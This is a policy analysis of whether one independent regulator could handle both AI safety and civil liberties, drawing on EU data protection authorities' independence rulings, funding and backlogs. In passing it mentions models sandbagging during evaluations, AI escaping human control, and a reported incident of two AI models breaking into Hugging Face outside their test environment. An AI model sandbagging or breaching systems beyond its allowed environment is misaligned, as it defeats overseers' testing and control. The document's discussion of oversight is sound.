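# Can One Independent AI Regulator Guard Both Safety and Civil Liberties?

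## Data protection authorities and the proposal for a single AI regulator

A combined AI regulator would be one public body responsible for both preventing catastrophes from advanced AI and protecting people's rights against AI systems and the companies and governments that use them. No regulator has a long record of doing both. The closest equivalent is the data protection authority, an independent public body that enforces data protection law, handles complaints, and can investigate, issue orders and impose fines. These authorities have spent years defending one right against both companies and the state, and their record is probably the best guide to whether a single AI regulator could guard both safety and civil liberties. Civil liberties are freedoms, such as privacy, expression and due process, that people hold against the state and other powerful actors. EU law uses the broader category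 of fundamental rights.

The question became practical on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, gained the power to investigate and fine the companies that develop them. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission lists the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address. These include cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, disasters with nuclear, chemical or biological material, manipulation of people, and threats to their fundamental rights. One office is therefore responsible for enforcing rules on both safety and fundamental rights. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The office sent its first formal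 requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for the providers of the most advanced models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

There are also a growing number of proposals for new bodies, and the recent ones focus first on safety. US senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 for a permanent AI Safety Board inside the Department of Commerce, as Mills reported in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026). The EU has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Anyone who drafts such a proposal has to decide whether the new body should also protect rights or leave that to other institutions.

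### What a data protection authority does

Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to the protection of their personal data. Its third paragraph, in the text published by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), makes compliance subject to "control by an independent authority". An EU government that put its data protection authority under a minister's orders would therefore breach the Charter as well as an ordinary statute. Eurac Research, a research institute in northern Italy, points out that no other provision of the Charter has its own supervisory body.

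Articles 51 to 59 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, set out the rules for data protection authorities. Article 52 requires each authority to act with "complete independence". According to a University of Groningen textbook, this includes financial and organisational independence, and members may not seek or accept outside instructions or take on conflicting work.

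The GDPR's section on *Competence, tasks and powers* sets out 22 tasks for each data protection authority. An authority handles complaints from individuals, investigates in response to a complaint or on its own initiative, advises parliament and government on new laws, and tells companies and the public what the rules are. Its less obvious duties include approving codes of conduct, accrediting the bodies that monitor them, and following developments in information technology. FRA's *GDPR in practice* (2024), a study based on 70 interviews with officials of the authorities in all 27 member states, treats supervision and advice as the two pillars of the mandate. The officials regarded supervision as their core task.

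Data protection authorities have strong powers on paper. An authority can order a company to hand over any information it needs, obtain access to all the personal data involved, and enter the premises to inspect equipment. If it finds a breach, it can reprimand the company, order it to comply by a set date, have data erased, stop data flows to another country, or ban the processing temporarily or permanently. It can also fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the gravest breaches. The AI Act's ceiling for providers of general-purpose AI models is €15 million or 3% (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A ban can hurt a company more than a fine, since a service that relies on personal data cannot operate without it.

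These powers also apply to the state. *CHAPTER VI Independent supervisory authorities* of the EU's directive on police data requires national law to give the authorities effective corrective powers over police forces, such as the power to ban data processing. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, can ban their data processing, fine them, or refer a case to the Court of Justice (EDPS, 2021). The main exception is that no authority supervises how courts use data when deciding cases.

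Suppose that a man in Vienna asks a social network for the data it holds on him and gets no reply. He can complain free of charge through a form on the Austrian data protection authority's website. The authority must handle his complaint, investigate it as far as is appropriate, and update him within a reasonable period. If the network has its main EU establishment in Dublin and treats users across Europe the same way, the Irish authority leads the case. Under this "one-stop-shop" system, a company active in several EU countries deals mainly with one authority. The Irish authority obtains the company's account and prepares a draft decision with its counterparts in other countries. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to comply and may also fine it. The company can then go to court, as can the complainant, who can also sue if an authority fails to answer in time. Some officials FRA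 interviewed said that court challenges by both companies and complainants were increasing, and that defending them took a lot of money and staff time.

### What the two jobs require

Catastrophic risk means the risk of harm on a very large scale from AI, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. The AI Act uses a different and broader term, systemic risk. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 3* of the Act, a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

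- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the chain of businesses that build on the model.

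Recital 110 of the Act gives examples of systemic risk ranging from major accidents to the spread of discriminatory content. A frontier model that marked down millions of job applicants could therefore pose a systemic risk without endangering anyone's life.

The rights half of this definition gets less attention in the working rules. Most providers of the most advanced models follow a voluntary Code of Practice, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. However, each company determines for itself, case by case, whether its model poses any of these other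 risks.

A regulator needs more than chat access to a model to control catastrophic risk, because testers have to find out what a determined attacker could extract from it and what it might do if left to act on its own. Under the Code, evaluation teams get access, where appropriate, to the model's internal workings and written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also get a computing budget and enough time, with at least 20 business days considered appropriate for most tests. They have to allow for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms during testing. These terms apply to both the companies' own teams and the outside evaluators they bring in. A regulator that wants to check the results needs much the same access, computing budget and time, as well as staff with the expertise to use them.

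The regulator also needs to hear about accidents early. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting outside their test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steers AI Act matters in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The Code sets deadlines for reporting such incidents. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for an infringement of fundamental rights law. There is a decent argument for this order, because a blackout does its damage within hours and a pattern of discrimination may take weeks to establish. But the order still puts fundamental rights last, and a regulator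 that staffs itself to meet the deadlines will adopt the same priorities.

An AI regulator's job differs most from data protection work in its timing. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of 76 experts on 27 possible measures, found that three stood out: incident reports and the sharing of security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. Data protection authorities rarely review projects before they start. The GDPR obliges organisations to consult the authority before starting a project if their own assessment shows a high risk, but the officials interviewed by FRA received very few such requests.

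Some authority must be able to take a model off the market as a last resort. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A Commission spokesman said in September 2026 that it could do so "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

Someone who loses a job offer, a loan or a benefit payment because of an AI system's output needs an explanation, a place to complain and a remedy. The AI Act is fairly generous on explanations. Article 86 entitles people to a clear account, from the organisation that used the system, of the part that certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision with serious effects on them. The Act is much weaker on complaints than the GDPR, which gives the man in Vienna a right to an investigation and an answer. Anyone may complain under Article 85 to a market surveillance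 authority, the national body that checks whether products meet legal requirements and can order them off the market. But according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*, that body need only take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and follow its own procedures, so the complaint may serve only as a useful tip.

A rights regulator must also be willing to act against the government that funds it. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* lists nine practices that the Act prohibits, including the use of AI to predict whether an individual will commit a crime and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Public bodies are the likely offenders in both cases. For a safety regulator, the government is more often a partner that has knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that the regulator lacks,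 and a regulator would find it awkward to investigate an agency it depends on for intelligence.

The number of supervised organisations also differs. The experts who led the drafting of the Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules. A data protection authority supervises every shop, hospital and ministry in its territory that holds personal data.

### Three ways to arrange the work

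A combined AI regulator is a single body responsible for both controlling catastrophic risks and protecting rights. It can take two forms, and there is an obvious alternative to both.

In the simplest form of a single regulator, the same commissioners decide whether a model is too dangerous to release and whether a welfare claimant got a fair explanation. They can settle conflicts between safety and rights quickly, with all the facts in front of them. But they can also divert resources from one duty to the other, and outsiders may not notice for years.

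Another option is one body with separate divisions, each with its own head and perhaps its own budget. The divisions can share engineers and evidence. How much protection the separation gives depends on details such as who can overrule whom and who can move staff.

The alternative to a single regulator is a set of separate bodies with legal duties to consult each other and share information. This makes their disagreements public and prevents any of them from quietly taking another's funding. However, decisions take longer, and a case may go unhandled because each body leaves it to another.

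The EU currently divides AI oversight among several bodies. The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models and on some of the AI systems built on them. According to the European Commission, national authorities deal with most other systems, and the EDPS covers AI in the EU's own institutions. For systemic risk, the AI Office is already responsible for both safety and civil liberties under one leadership. But it is part of the Commission, the EU's executive, so it lacks the independence that the Charter guarantees for data protection.

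### Why this precedent, and how to test it

Data protection authorities are a useful comparison because they have a duty to defend individuals' rights against the government, and they face many of the same technology companies that an AI regulator would. All 27 EU countries also apply the same regulation with different budgets and politics, so we can compare results, which is rarely possible with regulators. Nuclear and aviation regulators know far more about preventing disasters, but they do not exist to defend individuals' rights against the government, so we can learn little from their record about whether that duty survives inside a body with other urgent work. The obvious weakness of using data protection authorities is that none of them was set up to judge whether a model could help somebody build a weapon.

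The record of data protection authorities can be judged by six tests. The first is independence, in law and in daily practice, because a regulator that a minister can pressure will not switch off the ministry's own system. The second is capacity, which depends on money, staff numbers and whether people who could work at an AI company will take the job. The third is reach across borders, because a company can release a model in every country on the same day, while most regulators' powers stop at the national border. The fourth is speed, because some of the harms unfold in days. The fifth is resistance to pressure from companies that can litigate for years and from governments that can rewrite the law. The sixth is fair treatment of both duties, which means that a body with several jobs keeps doing the ones that no one is pressing it to do.

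## Independence in law and in practice

A regulator's independence depends on who appoints its members, who can dismiss them, who sets its budget, who can give it instructions, and which jobs its members may hold before and after office. EU law is strict about dismissal and instructions but much looser about appointments and later careers, where the recent trouble in Ireland began.

### The rules in the GDPR

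The GDPR bans both outside instructions to an authority and any outside influence on it, "whether direct or indirect", according to *Article 52 GDPR. Independence*. That rules out a minister's private phone call as well as a formal order. The state may still monitor the authority's spending, and the courts may still review its decisions, according to the GDPR's recitals, as reprinted by the law firm Alston & Bird.

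Article 53 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) lets each member state choose whether parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body appoints the members of its data protection authority, and requires a transparent procedure. Candidates must have the qualifications, experience and skills for the job, particularly in data protection. The article does not bar people who have worked for the companies they would supervise.

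Members of the authority serve terms of at least four years, and a country can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. The authority also chooses its own staff and has a separate, public annual budget. But politicians decide the size of that budget, so a government can weaken an authority by underfunding it, without giving it any instructions.

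The GDPR itself bans members of a supervisory authority from conflicting work only during their term of office. Article 54 leaves each country to write its own prohibitions for the period afterwards, and sets no minimum wait before a former member can work for a company they supervised. A duty of secrecy continues after the member leaves, which protects the case files but does little about the member's general sense of which arguments work on the authority.

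### How the Court of Justice defined "complete independence"

The phrase "complete independence" predates the GDPR and comes from the EU's 1995 data protection directive. Governments could disagree about its meaning until the Court of Justice ruled against three of them between 2010 and 2014.

*Commission v Germany* concerned the authorities that supervised private companies in the German states. The state governments oversaw these authorities, and the European Commission asked the European Court of Justice to declare that this breached the directive. Germany replied that the oversight only ensured that the authorities acted lawfully (EDPS, 2010). The Court rejected this defence in March 2010. It held that an authority must be independent of the government as well as of the companies it supervises, because the government may have an interest in the outcome.

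According to the judgment, a government may have such an interest if it runs a project jointly with a private company or wants access to company databases for taxation or policing. It may also favour a company that matters to the local economy. The Commission did not have to prove that any state government had interfered. The mere risk of political influence was enough, because an authority might begin to anticipate what its overseers wanted, which the Court called "prior compliance".

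This reasoning applies fairly well to AI. A government that hopes to build up a national AI company, or that buys models for its armed forces, has the kind of interest the Court described. That interest could distort a decision about whether a model is too dangerous to release just as easily as a decision about somebody's privacy.

Germany also argued that an authority outside the government's control would be undemocratic. The Court answered that parliament could still define the authority's powers and require it to report, and that parliament or the government could appoint its leaders. According to SCL's *EU Commission and EDPS v Germany* (2010), the ruling effectively forced Germany to restructure its authorities. But more than a year later, the Commission was still formally asking Germany to comply (*European Commission requests Germany to ensure independence of data supervisory authority*,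 a notice reposted by Dissent, 2011).

A government can keep considerable influence over a regulator without giving it instructions, as *Commission v Austria* (2012) shows. Austria had already banned instructions to its data protection commission and considered that sufficient. But the official who managed the commission's daily business worked for the Federal Chancellery and had a superior there. The commission's office was part of the Chancellery and used its civil servants, and the Chancellor had a right to information about all aspects of the commission's work. The Court found that each of these arrangements breached the directive. The commission supervised the Chancellery, so an official whose promotion depended on a superior there had a reason to avoid annoying it. The Court did not insist on a separate budget, but the GDPR later did.

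András Jóri became Hungary's data protection commissioner in 2008 for a six-year term. In January 2012 Hungary abolished his post and created a new authority under someone else, which ended his term more than two and a half years early. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014) the Court accepted that a country may reorganise its data protection authority, but held that the country must let the person in office serve out the term unless one of the ordinary grounds for ending it applies. Otherwise any government could remove a regulator it found awkward by replacing the office. The judgment came only about five months before Jóri's term would have ended, and a ruling of this kind does not by itself return anyone to office.

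The Hungarian case is probably the most useful of the three for anyone drafting an AI law. AI regulators are new, and legislators will want to redesign them repeatedly, often for good reasons. A law that creates a combined regulator should therefore specify what happens to the regulator's members when a later law merges, splits or renames it.

### Industry ties in Ireland and a criminal investigation in Italy

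These three rulings all dealt with pressure from governments. The Irish disputes are about closeness to a company.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission matters more than most authorities because many of the largest technology companies have their main EU establishment in Dublin. In September 2025 the government named Niamh Sweeney as its third commissioner, for a five-year term from 13 October, according to the Irish government's *Minister Jim O'Callaghan announces appointment of a third Commissioner for Data Protection* (2025). Sweeney had been head of public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp. The Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission* reported that their parent company, Meta, had been one of the commission's main opponents in court for much of the previous 15 years. One member of the interview panel had worked as a lawyer for technology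 companies, and a rival candidate made an official complaint about this.

In October 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission about the appointment. The complaint focused on the selection process, as reported in The Irish Times' *ICCL submits complaint to European Commission over appointment of Niamh Sweeney* (2025). It also objected that the panel had no technical experts, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL complains to EU about DPC appointment* (2025). The council based its legal argument on a phrase from the German case, that authorities must be "above any suspicion of partiality", as quoted in The Record's *Former Meta lobbyist's appointment to Irish data commission 'conflict of interest'*.

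The Irish Department of Justice replied that it was "fully satisfied" with the appointment, according to the Irish Examiner's *Department 'fully satisfied' with appointment of ex-Meta lobbyist to Data Protection Commission*. A European Commission spokesperson said the Commission had no role in such appointments and no power to act on them, RTÉ reported. It is a little odd that the Commission took Hungary to court for removing a commissioner but treats the choice of one as a national matter, since a badly chosen commissioner can do the same damage for five years.

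A former colleague defended Sweeney in the Irish Examiner's *Big Tech defector Niamh Sweeney may be a vital asset*, arguing that someone with inside experience of Meta could strengthen the regulator. Bracy (2026), in *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment*, reports that Sweeney answered the criticism at a privacy conference in Washington in 2026, a day after the campaigner Max Schrems had pressed the issue there.

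The case for hiring regulators from industry is stronger for AI than for data protection, because many of the people who know how to test an advanced model have worked for one of the few companies that build them. A ban on industry experience would leave a safety unit short of experts. But someone who complains that a company's system treated them unfairly has good reason to distrust a regulator whose leaders came from that company. In a combined regulator, the same appointment could improve the work on safety while reducing trust in the work on rights.

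People also move in the other direction. Helen Dixon, who led the Irish commission until February 2024, moved in 2026 to a law firm that acts for Meta. The continuing duty of secrecy covers what a former commissioner knows about particular cases, but it does not address the worry that serving regulators may treat leniently the companies and law firms that could later employ them. A fixed waiting period would help, but it would also deter some good candidates, and an AI regulator already has to compete with the companies' salaries.

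Italy's parliament elects the four board members of the country's data protection authority, which is known abroad for blocking ChatGPT in 2023. In January 2026 prosecutors placed all four under investigation for suspected corruption and embezzlement. The authority's handling of a fine over Meta's smart glasses was also in dispute. The members denied wrongdoing, and one, Guido Scorza, resigned.

An investigation is not a finding of guilt, but the case shows a drawback of strong protection against dismissal, which shields corrupt members as well as honest ones. Regulators must be open to investigation, but not by the government they supervise. Italian prosecutors do not answer to ministers, which makes them better suited to the task than prosecutors who do.

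### Removal at will in the United States

The US has no general data protection authority. Its Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether intelligence programmes infringe Americans' civil liberties, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and some privacy laws against companies. President Trump removed members of both in 2025.

In January of that year the White House told the oversight board's three Democratic members to resign or face dismissal. It left the one Republican, Beth Williams, in place, and the fifth seat was already vacant. According to The Record, the board needs at least three members to start an inquiry or finalise recommendations, so the removals stopped it from doing either.

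Two of the three sued, and federal judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that their removal was illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Walton wrote that a power to remove members freely would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. His reasoning resembles the European Court's on prior compliance. But the D.C. Circuit suspended the order on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), and later put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided the FTC dispute, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

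The board's staff kept working in the meantime, and in 2026 they published a report supporting Section 702, the law under which US agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Senator Ron Wyden objected that the only remaining member was a former Trump appointee, while a spokesperson said that the staff were following rules the full board had adopted in October 2024, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Travis LeBlanc, one of the removed members, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that Williams could not issue reports or guidance on the board's behalf. Many readers will miss the difference between a staff report and a board report, so a board that cannot function can still appear to endorse the programmes it was set up to scrutinise.

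By law, the president could remove an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya without alleging any of these, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the restriction on removal was unconstitutional. They also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision Congress had relied on when it created independent commissions.

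The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to the president and be removable at will. It classed three FTC powers as executive: writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house, and suing companies in court. An AI regulator would need at least one of these powers to enforce anything, and most proposals would probably give it more than one.

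Chief Justice Roberts also defended the result on democratic grounds, arguing that voters know whom to blame when one elected person is in charge. This is a serious argument, and it may appeal to people who want a president to act quickly in an AI emergency. It is weaker for a catastrophe, because voters can assign blame only after the harm is done, and for the rights of an unpopular minority, because a president may lose no votes over their mistreatment.

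The exceptions are narrow. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld job protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct history, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). An AI agency has no comparable history. In *Slaughter*, the Court also distinguished enforcement from powers that are only "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress might therefore still be able to protect from removal the members of a body that studies AI systems and reports to Congress, if that body cannot give companies orders.

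This leaves Congress with two unattractive options. It can create an AI agency that has the power to keep a dangerous model off the market but whose leaders the president can dismiss, or it may be able to create a body whose members are protected from dismissal but that can only investigate and advise. The AI Safety Board proposed by senators Schatz and Warner faces the same problem if it is to give binding orders. Even an advisory body's protection is uncertain. The oversight board mostly reviews and advises, yet on 13 November James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging the appeals court to protect it. Four days later, an appeals panel was considering the removal of members from two little-known boards in light of *Slaughter* (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

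The Congressional Research Service lists several other ways Congress could limit a president's influence, such as requiring a minimum number of members before an agency acts, or a supermajority that includes the other party. These rules could stop a president from using an AI agency aggressively, for example to punish a company that had criticised the administration, but not from keeping the agency inactive. The oversight board's minimum-membership rule allowed a few dismissals to halt its work.

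Congress could also take powers back from an agency that has lost its independence. Justice Gorsuch pointed out that this might need a veto-proof majority, since a president would probably veto a bill that reduced presidential power. Congress should therefore consider the problem before it creates an AI agency. A regulator that can demand access to any model and any company's records threatens civil liberties if the president controls it, however good its safety work.

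### What the AI Act requires

The EU did not extend the GDPR's guarantees of independence to most national authorities under the AI Act. Article 70 requires these authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias" and governments to give them adequate resources, but it leaves most of the details to national law.

| | Data protection authority under the GDPR | National AI authority under Article 70 | AI Office |
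|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Parliament, government, head of state or independent body, by a transparent procedure | National law decides | The Commission decides |
| Dismissal | Only on limited grounds; term of at least four years | National law decides | Ordinary rules for Commission staff |
| Instructions | None from anybody | No express ban | From the Commission's leadership |
| Budget | Separate and public | Adequate resources, but no separate budget required | Part of the Commission's budget |

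A country could therefore give the work to an agency under a minister's oversight, an arrangement the Court barred the German states from using in data protection.

Article 74(8) sets a stricter rule for high-risk AI used in law enforcement, migration and border control, the justice system and democratic processes. A country must appoint as supervisor either its data protection authority or another body that meets the independence conditions in the EU's directive on police data, which closely match those in the GDPR. The principle seems to be that the state needs a more independent supervisor when it uses AI against people, but the Act applies it inconsistently. A system that decides who qualifies for welfare benefits is also high-risk and usually operated by a public body, yet Article 74(8) does not cover it. Its supervisor could therefore report to a government that wants to reduce spending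 on benefits.

The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no independence guarantee of its own. The EU treaties require commissioners to be independent of national governments, so a minister in Paris or Berlin cannot lawfully give the office orders. But the Commission also proposes legislation, negotiates trade agreements and promotes the European AI industry. A decision to fine an American AI company could therefore come before people who are in trade talks with Washington, which is one reason for proposals to move enforcement out of the Commission.

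## Staff, money and workload

The GDPR requires each government to give its data protection authority the staff, money and equipment it needs, but sets no minimum. The authority must deal with every complaint it receives, whatever its budget, and cannot control how many arrive. A combined AI regulator could easily end up in the same position, with a fixed budget and an open-ended duty.

### Who pays for a data protection authority

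Data protection authorities usually get their money from the state budget, which leaves them dependent on people they supervise. Ireland's authority received €29.12 million from the state in 2025, about two-thirds of it for pay, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025*. A few of the officials FRA interviewed saw a risk to independence where the ministry that approves an authority's budget also runs large databases of personal data.

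In Britain, organisations that handle personal data pay the data protection regulator an annual fee. So many organisations pay that the regulator doesn't depend much on any one of them. An AI regulator that charged only the developers of the most advanced models would have perhaps 5 to 15 payers, and might have to lay off staff if one of them left the market.

The Irish authority imposed about €531 million in fines in 2025, some 18 times its own funding, but once the courts confirm the fines, the money goes to the state rather than to the authority's budget. This rule is sensible because an authority funded by fines would have a reason to pursue rich companies rather than harmful ones, and to impose a fine where an order would protect people better. Such funding would suit a safety regulator even less, because in its most successful years nothing would go wrong and it would collect no fines.

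### Why complaints come first

A data protection authority cannot ignore a complaint, because the complainant can go to court if the authority does not respond. The authority can also open own-initiative investigations, which do not require a complaint, but nobody can sue if it doesn't, and usually nobody outside knows that it considered one. When staff run short, managers therefore tend to protect complaints work and cut these investigations, which is known as the crowding-out problem.

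The best evidence on staff, money and workload is the FRA study, which the European Commission requested before its 2024 review of the GDPR. FRA held 70 interviews between June 2022 and June 2023. At most authorities it spoke separately to three people: the head, an official in charge of international cooperation, and one in charge of complaints, investigations or sanctions.

An overwhelming majority said the GDPR had greatly increased their workload. Many authorities put complaints ahead of their other tasks, including advising on new laws and explaining the rules to the public. Some officials said their authority lacked the resources to open its own investigations into risky uses of data. FRA warned that this weakens oversight of public bodies in particular. That seems right, because people rarely find out what a ministry or police force does with their data, so they rarely know there is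 anything to complain about.

Hiring was the other main difficulty. Authorities need lawyers and IT specialists who understand data protection, and must compete with private companies for them. In some countries they must also recruit through general civil service competitions, which tend to attract generalists. They then have to train new staff on the job, which slows their work and lowers its quality.

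These views come from officials whose employers want larger budgets. FRA also did not count investigations, so the study cannot show how many inquiries never happened. But FRA had already found gaps in money and staff in 2010 and 2014, before the GDPR increased the workload. At least one authority has since announced that it will cut back its own investigations.

There is still a good case for the duty to handle every complaint. The Irish authority's report describes an employee of the Irish Prison Service who objected to its use of security cameras to monitor staff attendance. The authority found that the service had not shown why it needed the footage for a disciplinary case, and issued a formal reprimand. A regulator that chose all its own cases would probably never have looked at this one. The duty also makes it harder for a timid authority, or one that is too close to industry, to do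 nothing.

### Ireland's growing backlog

The Irish authority had its busiest year in 2025, with 16,160 new cases. Its figures show what happens when demand grows much faster than funding:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State funding | About €28.1 million | €29.12 million | About +4% |
| New cases | 11,091 | 16,160 | +45% |
| Cases concluded | 10,510 | 11,734 | +12% |
| Cases added to the backlog | 581 | 4,426 | More than sevenfold |
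| Added backlog as a share of new cases | 5% | 27% | |

The number of cases the authority finished grew faster than its funding that year. It still finished about 4,400 fewer cases than it received, a shortfall of 27% of the year's intake.

A "case" in these figures can be a complaint or a request for advice. Only 3,385 of the new cases entered the formal complaints process. The authority concluded 2,569 formal complaints during the year, but 1,691 of these dated from earlier years. By the end of 2025, it had therefore concluded only about a quarter of that year's new formal complaints. The Data Protection Commission acknowledged that the rise in cases had lengthened its response times.

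The authority also reported that many complainants now use AI to write their complaints, which adds to the amount and complexity of the paperwork. It did not estimate how much of the 45% rise this explains. With AI, a long complaint with legal citations takes almost no effort to write, but staff still have to find out what happened. The authority said these complaints are often inaccurate or invalid, which slows its work on the real problem. A regulator for AI should expect at least as many AI-written complaints.

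A lot of the work has little to do with privacy. Complaints solely about access to personal data made up 42% of the total, and most grew out of another grievance, such as a quarrel with an employer, a dispute over money or poor customer service. People use the right of access because it is free and the other side has to reply. They would probably use a right to an explanation of an AI decision in the same way.

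The Irish authority continued its larger investigations despite the pressure. In 2025 it concluded four large-scale inquiries and announced three new ones, including one into the use of Europeans' data from the social network X to train AI models. One possible reason is that the authority has three teams for large inquiries, each under its own deputy commissioner, and separate units for complaints. The overload then mainly lengthens the wait for complainants. The authority also had 295 staff at the end of the year, which is a lot for a country of 5.4 million people, although many of its cases concern users across Europe.

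### Smaller authorities in Austria and Portugal

Austria's authority had 53 employees and 19 trainees in 2024 to enforce the data protection rights of 9 million people, according to EDRi's *Budget cuts incapacitate Austrian DPA* (2025). It received 3,813 complaints that year and imposed 62 fines. Because Austrian law treats trainees as a material expense, the authority used them to get around a shortage of permanent posts. But trainees have to leave after 12 months, so the authority keeps losing people it has just trained.

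The Austrian government then cut the authority's budget for 2026, and the authority announced that it would be unable to replace most of the trainees. It also adopted as official policy what FRA's interviewees described. It would concentrate on complaints because the law requires it to, comment on draft laws only in exceptional cases, and open its own investigations only if somebody outside supplied concrete grounds to suspect a serious breach.

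Two campaign groups, noyb and epicenter.works, complained to the European Commission that Austria was breaking its duty to fund its data protection authority properly. The groups conclude in noyb's *Budget cuts paralyse Austrian DPA* that the authority will no longer investigate companies on its own initiative. This is slightly overstated, since a good tip can still start a case. But someone outside the authority must first notice the problem, and the most useful investigations are often into things outsiders cannot see.

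Max Schrems of noyb argued that proper enforcement would pay for itself, and that a fine on Google alone could cover Austria's €6 billion share of a rail tunnel under the Alps. But Austria could not safely budget for such a fine, because Ireland is the lead authority for Google and would normally run the case.

Portugal's authority opened 2,037 investigations in 2025 and carried out 244 inspections, twice as many as in 2024. It imposed two fines totalling €47,000, the trade publication PPC Land (2026) reported. The authority blamed the small number of fines on a shortage of staff, especially people who know how to run a fining case, as well as gaps in the law and a procedure still done on paper. It also issued 254 warnings, so the number of fines understates its work.

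More money alone would probably not have solved Portugal's problem. The authority spent €2.57 million in 2025, against an initial budget of €3.75 million. It recruited 19 people but lost 11, and finished the year with 36, the most it has ever had. An authority that loses so many staff will struggle to use a larger budget, particularly if each new case handler has to learn an awkward procedure. In September 2025 the authority sent parliament a draft law to move the whole procedure online.

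Other authorities are better off. According to PPC Land, Germany has one data protection official for about every 77,000 people, Belgium one for every 131,000, Spain one for every 260,000 and Romania one for every 657,000. These ratios are only a rough guide, since the same article gives Ireland 175 staff, 120 fewer than the Irish authority reports. Spain and Portugal have similar ratios, but Spain penalises far more companies. Spain's authority has 189 people, enough to keep a specialist team for fines, while an office of 36 can hardly spare one. This suggests that 27 small national AI regulators would achieve less than the same staff working together.

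FRA acknowledged that governments had raised budgets and staff numbers when the GDPR took effect. The authorities complain that their work has grown faster, partly because later EU laws gave them new tasks. One is supervising a border system that will hold the biometric data of hundreds of millions of travellers.

### How many people work at the AI Office

The 36 people Stan reported when the AI Office gained its new powers were only its evaluation unit. Earlier in the year, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the whole office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, citing a Commission reply to a member of the European Parliament. The two units are probably the same group counted at different times.

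A second unit deals with regulation and compliance. Together the two units had 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). This is probably the fairest count of the staff enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, because a case against a provider needs lawyers as well as testers.

The office has grown considerably. In late 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff, only about 30 of them working on the AI Act.

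| People | Who the figure covers | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 85 | Whole AI Office | Late 2024 | Voss |
| More than 140 | Whole AI Office | First half of 2026 | Pisonero Hernández |
| Over 40 | AI safety unit | First half of 2026 | Pisonero Hernández |
| 36 | Evaluation unit | July 2026 | Stan |
| 71 | Safety and compliance units | July 2026 | Politis |
| About 40 | AI safety unit | September 2026 | New York Times, cited by Uuk |

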